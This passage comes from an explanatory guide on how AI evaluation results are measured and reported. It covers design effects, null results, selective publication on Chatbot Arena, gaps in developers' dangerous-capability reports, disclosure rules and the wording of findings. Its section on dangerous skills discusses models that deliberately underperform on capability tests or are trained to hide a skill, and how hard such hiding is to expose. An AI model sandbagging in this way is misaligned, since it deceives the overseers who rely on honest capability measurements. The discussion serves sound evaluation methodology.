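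The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If the *ρ* estimated from the older model's failures is 0.53, the design effect is 3.1. The 200 conversations are then equivalent to about 64 independent ones, and the bound rises to 4.7%.

Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each cluster have its own failure rate. With the same *ρ*, that gives a bound of about 3.4%. Both figures are more than twice the original 1.5%, and both assume that the new AI model's failures would cluster like the older one's.

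Reports also need to state whether they count prompts or replies. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) draws up to 50 replies to each question but counts distinct questions. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts, after sampling five responses to each. Kaur notes that readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

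### Low scores on dangerous skills

Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a test of hacking skill. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on its success rate, but only for similar tasks with the same prompts and tools. The model might succeed with better elicitation, or it might be deliberately underperforming. More failures on the same kind of task would lower the bound but wouldn't rule out either possibility.

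A positive control helps more. Kaur suggests measuring how often the procedure brings out the skill in a model known to have it. In one illustration, a team of experts succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and appears to succeed with 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. That failure gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The campaign counts as a single trial however many prompts the experts try, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

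The control must resemble the case that evaluators are worried about, so a cooperative model is a poor control for deliberate underperformance. If the experts would succeed with only 30% of dangerous models that were hiding the skill, the ratio is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and their failure is very weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. Evaluators could estimate the experts' success rate better with a model trained to hide the skill, though a model that learned to hide it in some other way might be harder to expose.

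### Three null results from 2026

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models can report that someone has altered their internal computation. The study measured the probability that a model's report would rank an altered run above an unaltered one, where 50% is guessing. The result was about 50.07% over 11,216 pairs of runs. The interval just excluded 50% because the sample was so large. Someone who reported only the significance test could have claimed that models can detect the changes.

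Ferrara gave the tightest margin that the data support, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, instead of choosing one. At the 5% level, any advantage over guessing is below 0.11 points. The same method gives 5.0 points for the two versions of the invented model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports similar figures as exclusion bounds. The term is useful because a margin that comes from the data shows which effects are too large to be plausible, but readers still have to decide whether the smaller ones matter.

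Ferrara also ran a positive control. A model trained to report the alterations was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the procedure could detect the ability when it was present.

The bound is less secure than it looks because it covers only sampling error. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence, instead of dropping them, moved the estimate by 32 times its own size. The 11,216 pairs also come from just two of the eight models. One of these always answered that nothing had changed, yet its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs, at about 65%. The null result is therefore convincing evidence about what those two models say when asked, but it doesn't show that current open models in general can't report on their own computation.

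Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, studied a program that warns AI agents when a tool returns a suspicious result. They found no effect in six control comparisons, listed minimum detectable effects of 17 to 23 points, and wrote that these results should not be read as showing equivalence. In one welcome null result, agents completed 74 of 114 fault-free tasks both with and without the warnings. The researchers reported that the warnings had rescued five tasks and spoiled five, rather than presenting the equal totals as proof that false alarms do no harm.

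They may even have been too cautious. The 95% interval for that comparison runs from −5.3 to 5.3 points, so the data seem to rule out effects larger than 5.3 points in either direction, well below the 17 points in their list.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), AI agents trade in a prediction market. Economic theory predicted that several changes, such as letting the agents exchange messages, would not affect the accuracy of the market's prices, so null results supported Galanis's hypotheses. Cautious standard errors normally protect against false findings, but here they made the predicted results easier to obtain. Galanis therefore repeated the analysis with less cautious standard errors and calculated the minimum detectable effect for each null result.

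Some of the null results were more informative than others. The study could have detected an effect of messages as small as 7% of a standard deviation. But for one of the harder markets, the smallest detectable effect of telling agents to trade strategically was larger than the typical error it might have reduced, and Galanis calls that null result uninformative. The agents also barely changed their messages when told to be strategic, so they may never have followed the instruction. If they didn't, the result can't show whether strategic trading matters.

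### The same rule for welcome and unwelcome results

Before a test, evaluators can write down the smallest difference that would matter, the number of independent items, the minimum detectable effect and the positive control that the instrument must pass. If the control fails, they should repair the instrument, whichever result they were hoping for. If it passes, the intervals determine what they report. For a margin of 3 points:

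| 95% interval includes zero | 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero | What the evaluators report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | We detected no difference, and any difference is smaller than 3 points. |
| Yes | No | We detected no difference, but the data allow one as large as the interval shows. |
| No | Yes | We detected a difference, but it is smaller than 3 points. |
| No | No | We detected a difference, which may be larger than 3 points. |

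Under the rule, the developer of the invented model should report the drop from 40 to 38 in the same way whether the result is disappointing or welcome. It should report that it detected no difference, that the new version might give way up to 5.8 points less often or 3.8 points more often, and that it would need about 825 questions to establish equivalence within 3 points. If the developer had trained the new version specifically to hold firm, the result would be disappointing, and it might want to say that the test was too small to show the improvement. If it had only made the model cheaper to run, the same result would be welcome, and it might want to say that nothing had changed. The developer should be as willing to run the extra questions after a welcome result as after a disappointing one.

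## Reporting every result, whatever its direction

A developer can describe each published result fairly and still mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. In the invented test, the model dropped 10% of its correct answers after a neutral request to check, 20% after an objection, and 31% after an objection on 100 unpublished questions. A developer could truthfully announce only that its model keeps 90% of its correct answers when a user asks it to check them, while a critic could truthfully announce only that the model abandons nearly a third of its correct answers on questions it hasn't seen. Either statement alone would give readers a poor idea of how the model behaves.

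### How selection inflates a score

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. It can change a score substantially even when every measurement is made honestly. Suppose the developer has ten variants of the invented model, each of which would keep 80% of its correct answers in the long run. The developer tests each variant on 200 newly drawn questions, so each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and some variants will score above 80% by luck and others below. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the developer publishes only the best score, it will be about 84.3%, or 4.3 points too high.

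| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.3 |

A researcher who wanted a striking failure could do the same thing in reverse and report the worst variant, which would score about 75.7%.

An ordinary error bar doesn't account for choosing the best of several variants. A single variant's 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true score. For the best of ten, the chance is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

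The excess is smaller if all ten variants answer the same 200 questions, because an easy set of questions then helps all of them equally. If the variants also behave identically on each question, only the variation between runs is left, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The best score is then about 2.7 points too high.

In practice, variants usually differ in quality, so developers have good reason to test several and release the best. If the variants' true scores also had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the winner would score about 6.1 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead would be real. The developer can find out how much is real by testing the winner again on new questions. If it publishes that second score, along with the number of variants it tried, the selection no longer biases the result.

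Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. If a model is as good as its rival on ten benchmarks, it will come out ahead on about five of them by luck. A developer that publishes only those five can show its model winning every comparison. Leaving out the one rival that beat its model, or trying several prompts and reporting only the best result, would have much the same effect.

The decision to stop testing can also be selective. If the makers compare two equally good versions after every 40 questions, up to 200, and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, because they may test for one five times.

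### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

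Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The method assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate, which is no longer true if a company picks the best of several scores.

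Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere that testing 20 raises it by about 50.

They also ran a trial on the site itself, entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

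LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's results depend on a spread in scores between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. This criticism seems right, because the best of ten variants would gain 100 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is a lot for versions of one model.

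LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13 points too high. That is far less than 100 points, but it could still raise a model several places, because four models fit within a 17-point gap.

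LMArena also points out, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because selection takes advantage of this kind of noise. A company would gain nothing from it if identical copies always got the same score.

A better defence is that the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and nobody has selected those votes, so the bias shrinks with time. It may shrink slowly. If the site pools the old and new votes, a model with 3,000 votes from the selection stage and 2,000 new ones would keep about three fifths of its original excess.

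The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider can test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, to test nine unreleased models. Equal access would make the ranking fairer, but it wouldn't remove the bias in the scores, and it would help only the companies that could afford to build many variants.

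Private testing may bring a second advantage, because companies can train on the prompts that users send to their models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

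Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The policy LMArena adopted on 27 May 2025 instead gives the results for unreleased variants only to the company, and sets no limit on how many it can test. The policy marks a released model's score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company was testing more than 10 variants at the same time. A company that tests exactly 10 avoids the label, although its best score will, on average, be about 1.5 standard errors too high.

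The study is strong evidence that companies could choose which scores to publish, and that at least one had many variants to choose from. It can't show how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores. It also doesn't establish that Meta set out to exploit the noise, since a company near the end of a project usually has several candidates and has to choose one.

### The evidence on developers' own reports

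Outside researchers can study records from Chatbot Arena, but they have no equivalent for the tests that developers run internally, so they have to work from what the developers publish.

To check whether published scores are right, Epoch AI, a research group, compared them with scores from its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It tested one leading model from each of eight companies and found no significant difference for any of them. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

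The comparison is evidence against large exaggerations but not against small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a test of one model would reliably detect only a discrepancy of about 6 to 9 points or more. The eight results are more informative together. One, for Mistral, came from an outside evaluator. In six of the other seven, the company reported a higher score than Epoch AI obtained, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The average gap was 1.1 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.1. The data are therefore consistent with either no inflation or inflation of a point or two. Companies might also get slightly higher scores because they know better how to prompt their own models.

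Epoch AI could compare only published scores, so even perfect agreement would not show whether results had been reported selectively. A report could leave out half the tests and still give accurate scores for the rest.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at a much larger collection of 101,843 published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

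Different settings could explain much of this disagreement, but readers usually can't check. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a result, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

These figures show that most scores come with little documentation, but not whose scores were too high. Some of the missing details may be in the original reports and absent only from the databases that Reuel and colleagues used. The collection also contains only published results, so it can't show how many evaluations developers ran but didn't report.

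A closer reading of a few reports gives more indication of direction. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each report with STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin had helped to write for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills. Two of the three analysts usually judged each evaluation independently, and then all three discussed any disagreements. They also invited the companies to respond.

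Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion about the model's abilities wrong. On its highest-scoring evaluation, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions made the models look less dangerous. The Gemini report compared the new model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.)

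In its o3 report, OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran the harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may therefore have hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

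SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't have chosen the easier format to avoid it. The STREAM checklist also came after the o3 report. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, so their results are probably better than the industry average at the time. The three reports they studied are now well over a year old, and current practice may be different.

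Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, makes a more serious criticism of reports from the same period. The companies published tests of dangerous skills and concluded that their models were safe enough, but mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. It also said that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have crossed its threshold for high risk. It didn't say how it had decided that o3 was still below the threshold, or what score would have led it to decide otherwise.

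This part of the argument is convincing because anyone can check whether a report contains the explanation. An unexplained conclusion may still be correct, since the companies may have had good reasons that they did not disclose.

Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies underestimate their models, often by a large margin. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude, while METR had obtained 0.51 for the same version. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

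All of these errors make a model look safer, but Stein-Perlman calls the examples "cherry-picked" because too little information is public for a systematic analysis. They show that large underestimates have happened but not how common they are. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind's revision also went against what a company would presumably prefer, which counts somewhat against a deliberate attempt to hide ability.

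None of this work can establish motive. A confidence interval could be missing because of haste, habit, fear of helping a rival, or a wish to hide a weak result, and a reader couldn't tell which. The evidence on which way results are biased is suggestive at best. Published benchmark scores seem about right or slightly high, while scores on tests of dangerous skills may often be too low. Outsiders could learn much more if they knew which evaluations each company had run.

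### What a complete report contains

In its guidance, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to state, at a minimum, the evaluation's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

The American document is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks whose last part covers analysis and reporting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as an initial public draft, released on 30 January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. Its list of updates shows none, although it includes a later draft on another subject that is open for comment until February 2027. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation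 of Large Language Models* (2026) still cited the January draft.

ISED's list would greatly improve most reports. But a developer could run ten evaluations, document three of them perfectly and never mention the other seven. A procedure that also deals with selection would need a few additions:

1. List every evaluation that anyone started on the model, with its date and result. If a run has no result, say why.
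2. Give the result of each planned analysis, in the order of the plan, and mark everything else as exploratory. Explain each departure from the plan.
3. Report every check of the instrument, including the ones that it failed, and say what changed afterwards.
4. Record the exact model version, prompts, temperature, tools, number of attempts and grader. If several settings were in use, give the score for each.
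5. Give an interval for every score, and say how many variants, prompts or models the evaluators chose from.
6. Disclose who paid for the work, who chose the tests, and whether the developer could see, change or block the report.
7. Keep a dated list of corrections, with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change.

The makers of the invented test could summarise their work like this, with some further invented details:

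| What the makers ran | In the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grader on 20 clear cases | Yes | Failed, with 2 misjudged; passed after repair, with none misjudged |
| Objection, 200 questions | Yes | 20.0% dropped (interval 14.5% to 25.5%) |
| Neutral request, same questions | Yes | 10.0% dropped (5.8% to 14.2%) |
| Difference between the two | Yes | 10.0 points (5 to 15); just meets the prediction of at least 10 |
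| Objection at temperature zero, same questions | No | 16.5% dropped |
| Objection, 100 unpublished questions | No | 31% dropped (22% to 40%) |

The table shows that the announcements from the developer and the critic both left out most of the evidence. It also shows that the makers ran two tests they hadn't planned, one of which came out better for the model and the other worse.

Evaluators may run too many tests to describe each one in a report. A team might start hundreds of runs in a week, many of which crash or serve only to find errors in the code. The evaluators could have their software log each run automatically, publish the log as a file, and put only a summary in the report. They would need a rule for leaving out technical failures, such as dropping any run that stopped before producing a score. Without one, they could exclude an unwelcome result by calling it a technical failure.

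A dishonest evaluator could still leave runs out of the log. Omitting runs is harder if someone outside the team keeps the log, or if it has to match the evaluator's bills for using the model. When a developer tests its own model on its own computers, an auditor with access to the internal records is probably the only effective check.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers decide what to look at more closely, though it doesn't tell them whether a result is biased. Both sides in the dispute over Chatbot Arena had an interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes for places on the leaderboard and LMArena's standing depends on people trusting it. Singh and colleagues disclosed their company's entries, including the four private variants submitted for the study. A reader who knows this might be more sceptical of the 100-point simulation, which favours Singh and colleagues' case, but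 still accept the trial with identical copies, whose basic point LMArena doesn't dispute.

Corrections can be one-sided, just as rechecks of a grader's verdicts can. It helps to review every published result on a fixed schedule, for instance after six months, and to require anyone who finds an error to report it whether correcting it raises or lowers the score.

### Withholding details without hiding results

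Some information should stay private. ISED names three kinds: datasets with dangerous content, such as instructions for making weapons; methods for getting past a model's safeguards; and test items that developers might otherwise train on. It suggests that evaluators share different amounts with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the full details to fix a problem. The public can still learn how the evaluators built and checked a dataset, and see an artificial example.

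When a report left out a detail for security reasons, Reed and colleagues gave it credit only if a third party had vouched for the missing information. This is one way to keep such secrecy from being used as an excuse.

Withholding results causes problems when the decision depends on what the results are. Suppose an agency tests ten models for hacking skill, and three exceed its danger threshold. It withholds those three results because they might tell criminals which models to use, and publishes the other seven. Readers who don't know about this policy are misled because they see only reassuring results. Those who do know about it can work out from the gaps which three models are dangerous, so the policy doesn't keep the secret from them.

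A sound rule therefore has to depend on what the agency knows before the test, such as the subject or the kind of item. The agency could publish no hacking scores for any model, or delay them all by six months. Either way, it would announce each test and send the full results to the same officials every time. Choosing the invented test's private questions at random follows the same principle.

Rules for reporting results can't anticipate every case. For example, a test might reveal a security flaw that attackers could use the next day, and delaying that report would be sensible even if nobody had planned for it. The evaluators could record the reason and the date, have someone with no stake in the result approve the delay, and set a publication date.

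Recent events in the United States show how hard it is to interpret a public body's silence. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed claims by unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why the reports on how safely AI systems performed were no longer public.

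The halt was partial. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. NIST's list also includes June and August assessments of two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, but no comparable assessment of an American model from those months.

There may be legitimate security reasons for this pattern, and nothing public shows that it depends on how well the models did. But readers can't tell whether the centre found American models safe, found them dangerous, or didn't test them. The centre could show whether it tested them, at little risk, by publishing a list of its tests without the scores.

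### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

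Companies that sign the chapter also give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must describe the relevant evaluations and their results, and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Because the samples are random, a company can't show regulators only its best examples. The public may get only a summary.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model of this size. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material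 they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 seems to require a company to publish a list of every evaluation it ran, so a company could probably meet its specific reporting duties and still choose which other results to publish. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A report that gave only the reassuring results might break that rule even if all its numbers were correct. But the state's attorney general would have to find out that the other results existed before bringing a case.

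## Wording a finding: hedging, understatement and overstatement

An evaluator who publishes every result still has to describe the results in words, and many readers will remember only the words. "The model sometimes gave way" and "the model gave way in a fifth of the conversations" are both true of the invented test, but they give different impressions of how often it happened. Writers therefore need a way to tell wording that expresses real doubt from wording that understates or overstates a finding.

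### Hedges and understatements

People often call any softening of a statement a "hedge". Hübler (1983), in *Understatements and Hedges in English*, used the word more narrowly and distinguished hedges from understatements. *Hedging*, an overview of the linguistic research, explains the difference with two examples. "It's a bit cold in here" is an understatement, because the speaker softens the content by claiming only a little cold. "It is cold in Alaska, I suppose" is a hedge, because the speaker leaves the content alone but commits to it less firmly. Prince, Frader and Bosk noticed much the same difference in how doctors talk to one another. A doctor who says "his feet were sort of blue" is describing a colour that isn't quite blue, while one who says "I think his feet were blue" is less sure that they were blue.

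Separating the size of a finding from the writer's certainty about it is useful in a report because different evidence bears on each. The estimate shows how large the finding is, while the interval and the known faults of the instrument show how sure the writer should be. A writer can get one right and the other wrong. For example, "The model undoubtedly gave way now and then" rightly expresses confidence that the behaviour occurs but makes it sound much rarer than one conversation in five.

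Skelton, another linguist, objected that Prince and colleagues' version of the division holds only in the abstract, not in language as people use it. The objection has some merit, since "The model may sometimes give way" could mean that the writer has doubts or that the behaviour occurs only in some conversations. Hübler also accepted that hedges and understatements both serve to make a sentence easier for the listener to accept.

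*Hedging* adds that whether a word is a hedge depends on the context. An editor therefore can't find understatements by searching a report for words like "slightly", and has to compare each sentence with the evidence. "Slightly" is accurate if a rate rose by one point, but an understatement if it rose by twenty.

### Why understatement works in conversation

*That's the understatement of the century* (Claridge, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of understatement, as Claridge first did in *Researching understatement in the history of English*. Emphatic understatement strengthens the meaning, as when "not bad" means "excellent". Restrictive understatement comes from modesty or detachment and may play a statement down, as when someone calls a hot curry "mildly hot".

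In conversation, understatement rarely misleads listeners who already know the facts. In one of Claridge's examples, an English person finds the Sahara "a bit too hot for my taste", and nobody concludes that it is pleasantly warm because everyone knows what the Sahara is like. Listeners can also object, as characters often do in the American soap opera scripts that Claridge studied. They call a weak description an understatement, then supply or imply a stronger one. But Claridge notes that understatement may be hard to recognise without enough shared knowledge, and people usually read a report because they don't yet know what it found.

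*Saying Less and Meaning Less* (Israel, 2006) helps explain what readers are likely to conclude from an understated finding. When a speaker says less than they could easily have said, the listener can infer that the stronger statement is false, or at least that the speaker can't vouch for it, which is why "some" usually suggests "not all". Alternatively, the listener can infer that the speaker means the stronger statement and is leaving them to work it out, as with "not the sharpest tool in the shed".

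Readers of a technical report expect the writer to claim as much as the evidence supports, so they will nearly always infer that the evidence didn't support a stronger claim. If the makers of a test write that the model gave way "in some conversations", a reader will reasonably assume that the makers would have written "a fifth" if that had been the proportion.

Israel also lists reasons for saying less, some generous, such as not wanting to give offence, and some selfish, such as not wanting to incriminate oneself or look foolish. A developer describing its own model and a researcher with a startling result could both have such reasons without noticing them.

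### One result in five wordings

The makers of the invented test could describe their main result in at least five ways.

| Kind of wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | The model dropped its correct answer in 40 of 200 conversations (20%; 95% interval 14.5% to 25.5%). |
| Justified hedge | The rate for questions like these is probably near 20%, but we asked only 200, so it could be as low as 14.5% or as high as 25.5%. |
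| Empty hedge | These results may suggest that the model could potentially drop correct answers in certain cases. |
| Understatement | The model occasionally dropped a correct answer. |
| Overstatement | The model abandons the truth when users push back. |

The empty hedge casts doubt on whether the model drops correct answers, which the makers know from dozens of examples. They are unsure of the exact rate, which the sentence doesn't mention. Some readers will also take four softening words in a row as a sign that the effect is tiny, and for them the hedge understates the finding.

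The understatement contains no hedge and sounds quite confident. The overstatement leaves out the 80% of conversations in which the model kept its answer, generalizes from one bare objection to every kind of pressure, and implies that the model knew the truth and abandoned it, which the test alone can't show.

### Four checks on a sentence

Writers can start by checking whether a hedge includes a reason for the uncertainty, such as that the evaluation used only 200 questions. "May suggest" includes no reason. Writers who can't complete the sentence "we are unsure because" should probably remove the hedge.

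The second check is whether more data, or a different kind of evidence, would remove the hedge. If neither would, the writer is only hedging out of habit. With 2,000 questions and the same rate, the interval would shrink to between 18.2% and 21.8%, and the makers could drop most of their caution about the number. They might also write that the rate could be higher if users proposed a wrong answer. More bare objections would not settle that, but a new test that included wrong answers would.

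The writer can also check the wording for bias by imagining the opposite result. Suppose the makers test a new version of the model on 200 fresh questions, and the rate either falls from 20% to 10% or rises from 20% to 30%. The evidence for a change would be about equally strong either way. If the makers would call the fall "a substantial improvement" but the rise "a possible slight increase", their wording favours one direction, even if each phrase looks defensible alone. They can prevent this by writing a sentence for each result before the test, with blanks for the numbers, and filing both with the plan.

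Finally, the writer can test a sentence by showing it to twenty people who haven't seen the result and asking each what percentage it suggests. If the typical answer for "occasionally" is 5% and the measured rate is 20%, the sentence understates the finding by 15 points. The answers will probably vary a lot, which is a good reason to print the number.

A claim can also change strength from one part of a report to another. *Communicating Science Under Uncertainty*, a conference abstract about research on whether animals can reflect on their own thinking, describes a way to check for this. For each paper, the researcher finds every statement of the main claim in the abstract and the discussion, rates its strength from 1 to 5, and compares the ratings. The makers of an AI evaluation could also rate the claims in their press release. The check matters most for summaries, because writers who are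 short of space tend to cut the qualifications first.

### Underclaiming in AI research

Most advice on wording in AI research warns against hype. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers on language processing had begun to make the opposite mistake of underclaiming, or implying that the best systems were much less capable than they were.

Citing an old result as if it described current systems can understate what those systems can do. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that small additions to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD could fool leading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test, but 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 and 77 on the altered versions, making about half as many errors. Researchers continued to cite the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems.

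Careful analysis takes time, which can have a similar effect. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019. Five studied only BERT, a 2018 model. BERT scored slightly below chance on one test of common sense, on which a later model of similar design scored 96%. A reader who compared the newest successes with the newest reports of failure would be comparing different generations of models. This delay matters more now that developers release important models every few months.

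If people build a test by keeping only the questions a particular model gets wrong, that model will score zero by construction, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman points out that one could build such a test against a careful human, using items on which reasonable people disagree. The low score results from how the makers chose the items and is weak evidence about ability, but some papers cited such results as evidence that language models don't understand language.

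Bowman's last kind of example is a philosophical argument whose conclusion researchers overstated. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is defined as a relation between language and the world outside it. On that definition, the argument doesn't predict how well a system will translate or answer questions, but others cited it as though it did.

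According to Bowman, underclaiming does three kinds of harm:

- It costs the field credibility, and researchers waste time on problems that newer systems no longer have.
- It makes present harms harder to reduce. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who call it useless, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased.
- It leaves people unprepared for more capable systems, because they don't realise how much progress there has been.

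The second point is an argument against understating on purpose. Understating what a harmful system can do, in the hope of discouraging companies from using it, may not work, because a system can be useful to its owner and harmful to somebody else. All three harms are plausible, though Bowman argues for them without measuring them. The citation errors are easier to establish, since anyone can look up which model a paper tested.

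Some early readers accepted Bowman's examples but doubted the explanation that researchers were overreacting to hype. They pointed out that academics also underclaim in fields without hype, often for simpler reasons. A researcher with a new method benefits if existing methods look bad, and others copy an old description without checking whether it still holds. Bowman largely agreed. One of the examples, a paper that cited the argument about meaning to motivate its own training technique, fits this account well.

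This objection affects what reviewers should look for. Suppose a new training method reduces the rate of dropped answers to 15%. Compared with an old model that drops 40%, the method seems to cut the rate by 25 points. Compared with the best current model, which drops 20%, it cuts the rate by 5. The first comparison overstates the new method by understating what existing models can do, and a reviewer watching only for boastful language would probably miss it.

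Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether the test's makers had set out to trick it or a similar model. Bowman applies this rule only to failures because researchers usually try to repeat a success with each new generation of models, but few check whether an old failure persists.

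### Understatement in climate science

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists had shown the same tendency, erring "on the side of least drama" by leaning towards the less alarming prediction.

Their main evidence comes from comparing what happened with the predictions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the panel predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The panel's projections also left out greenhouse gases from melting permafrost, which could add greatly to warming.

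The record is mixed. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming and more sea-level rise than followed, and its later temperature predictions were about right. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a few comparisons, and several of these use overlapping data. Even if nobody toned a prediction down, it can be too low because a computer model lacks some physical process.

Their interviews are more direct evidence of toning down, though they quote only a few people on the point. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' own best guesses for many scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of the reports, thought both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

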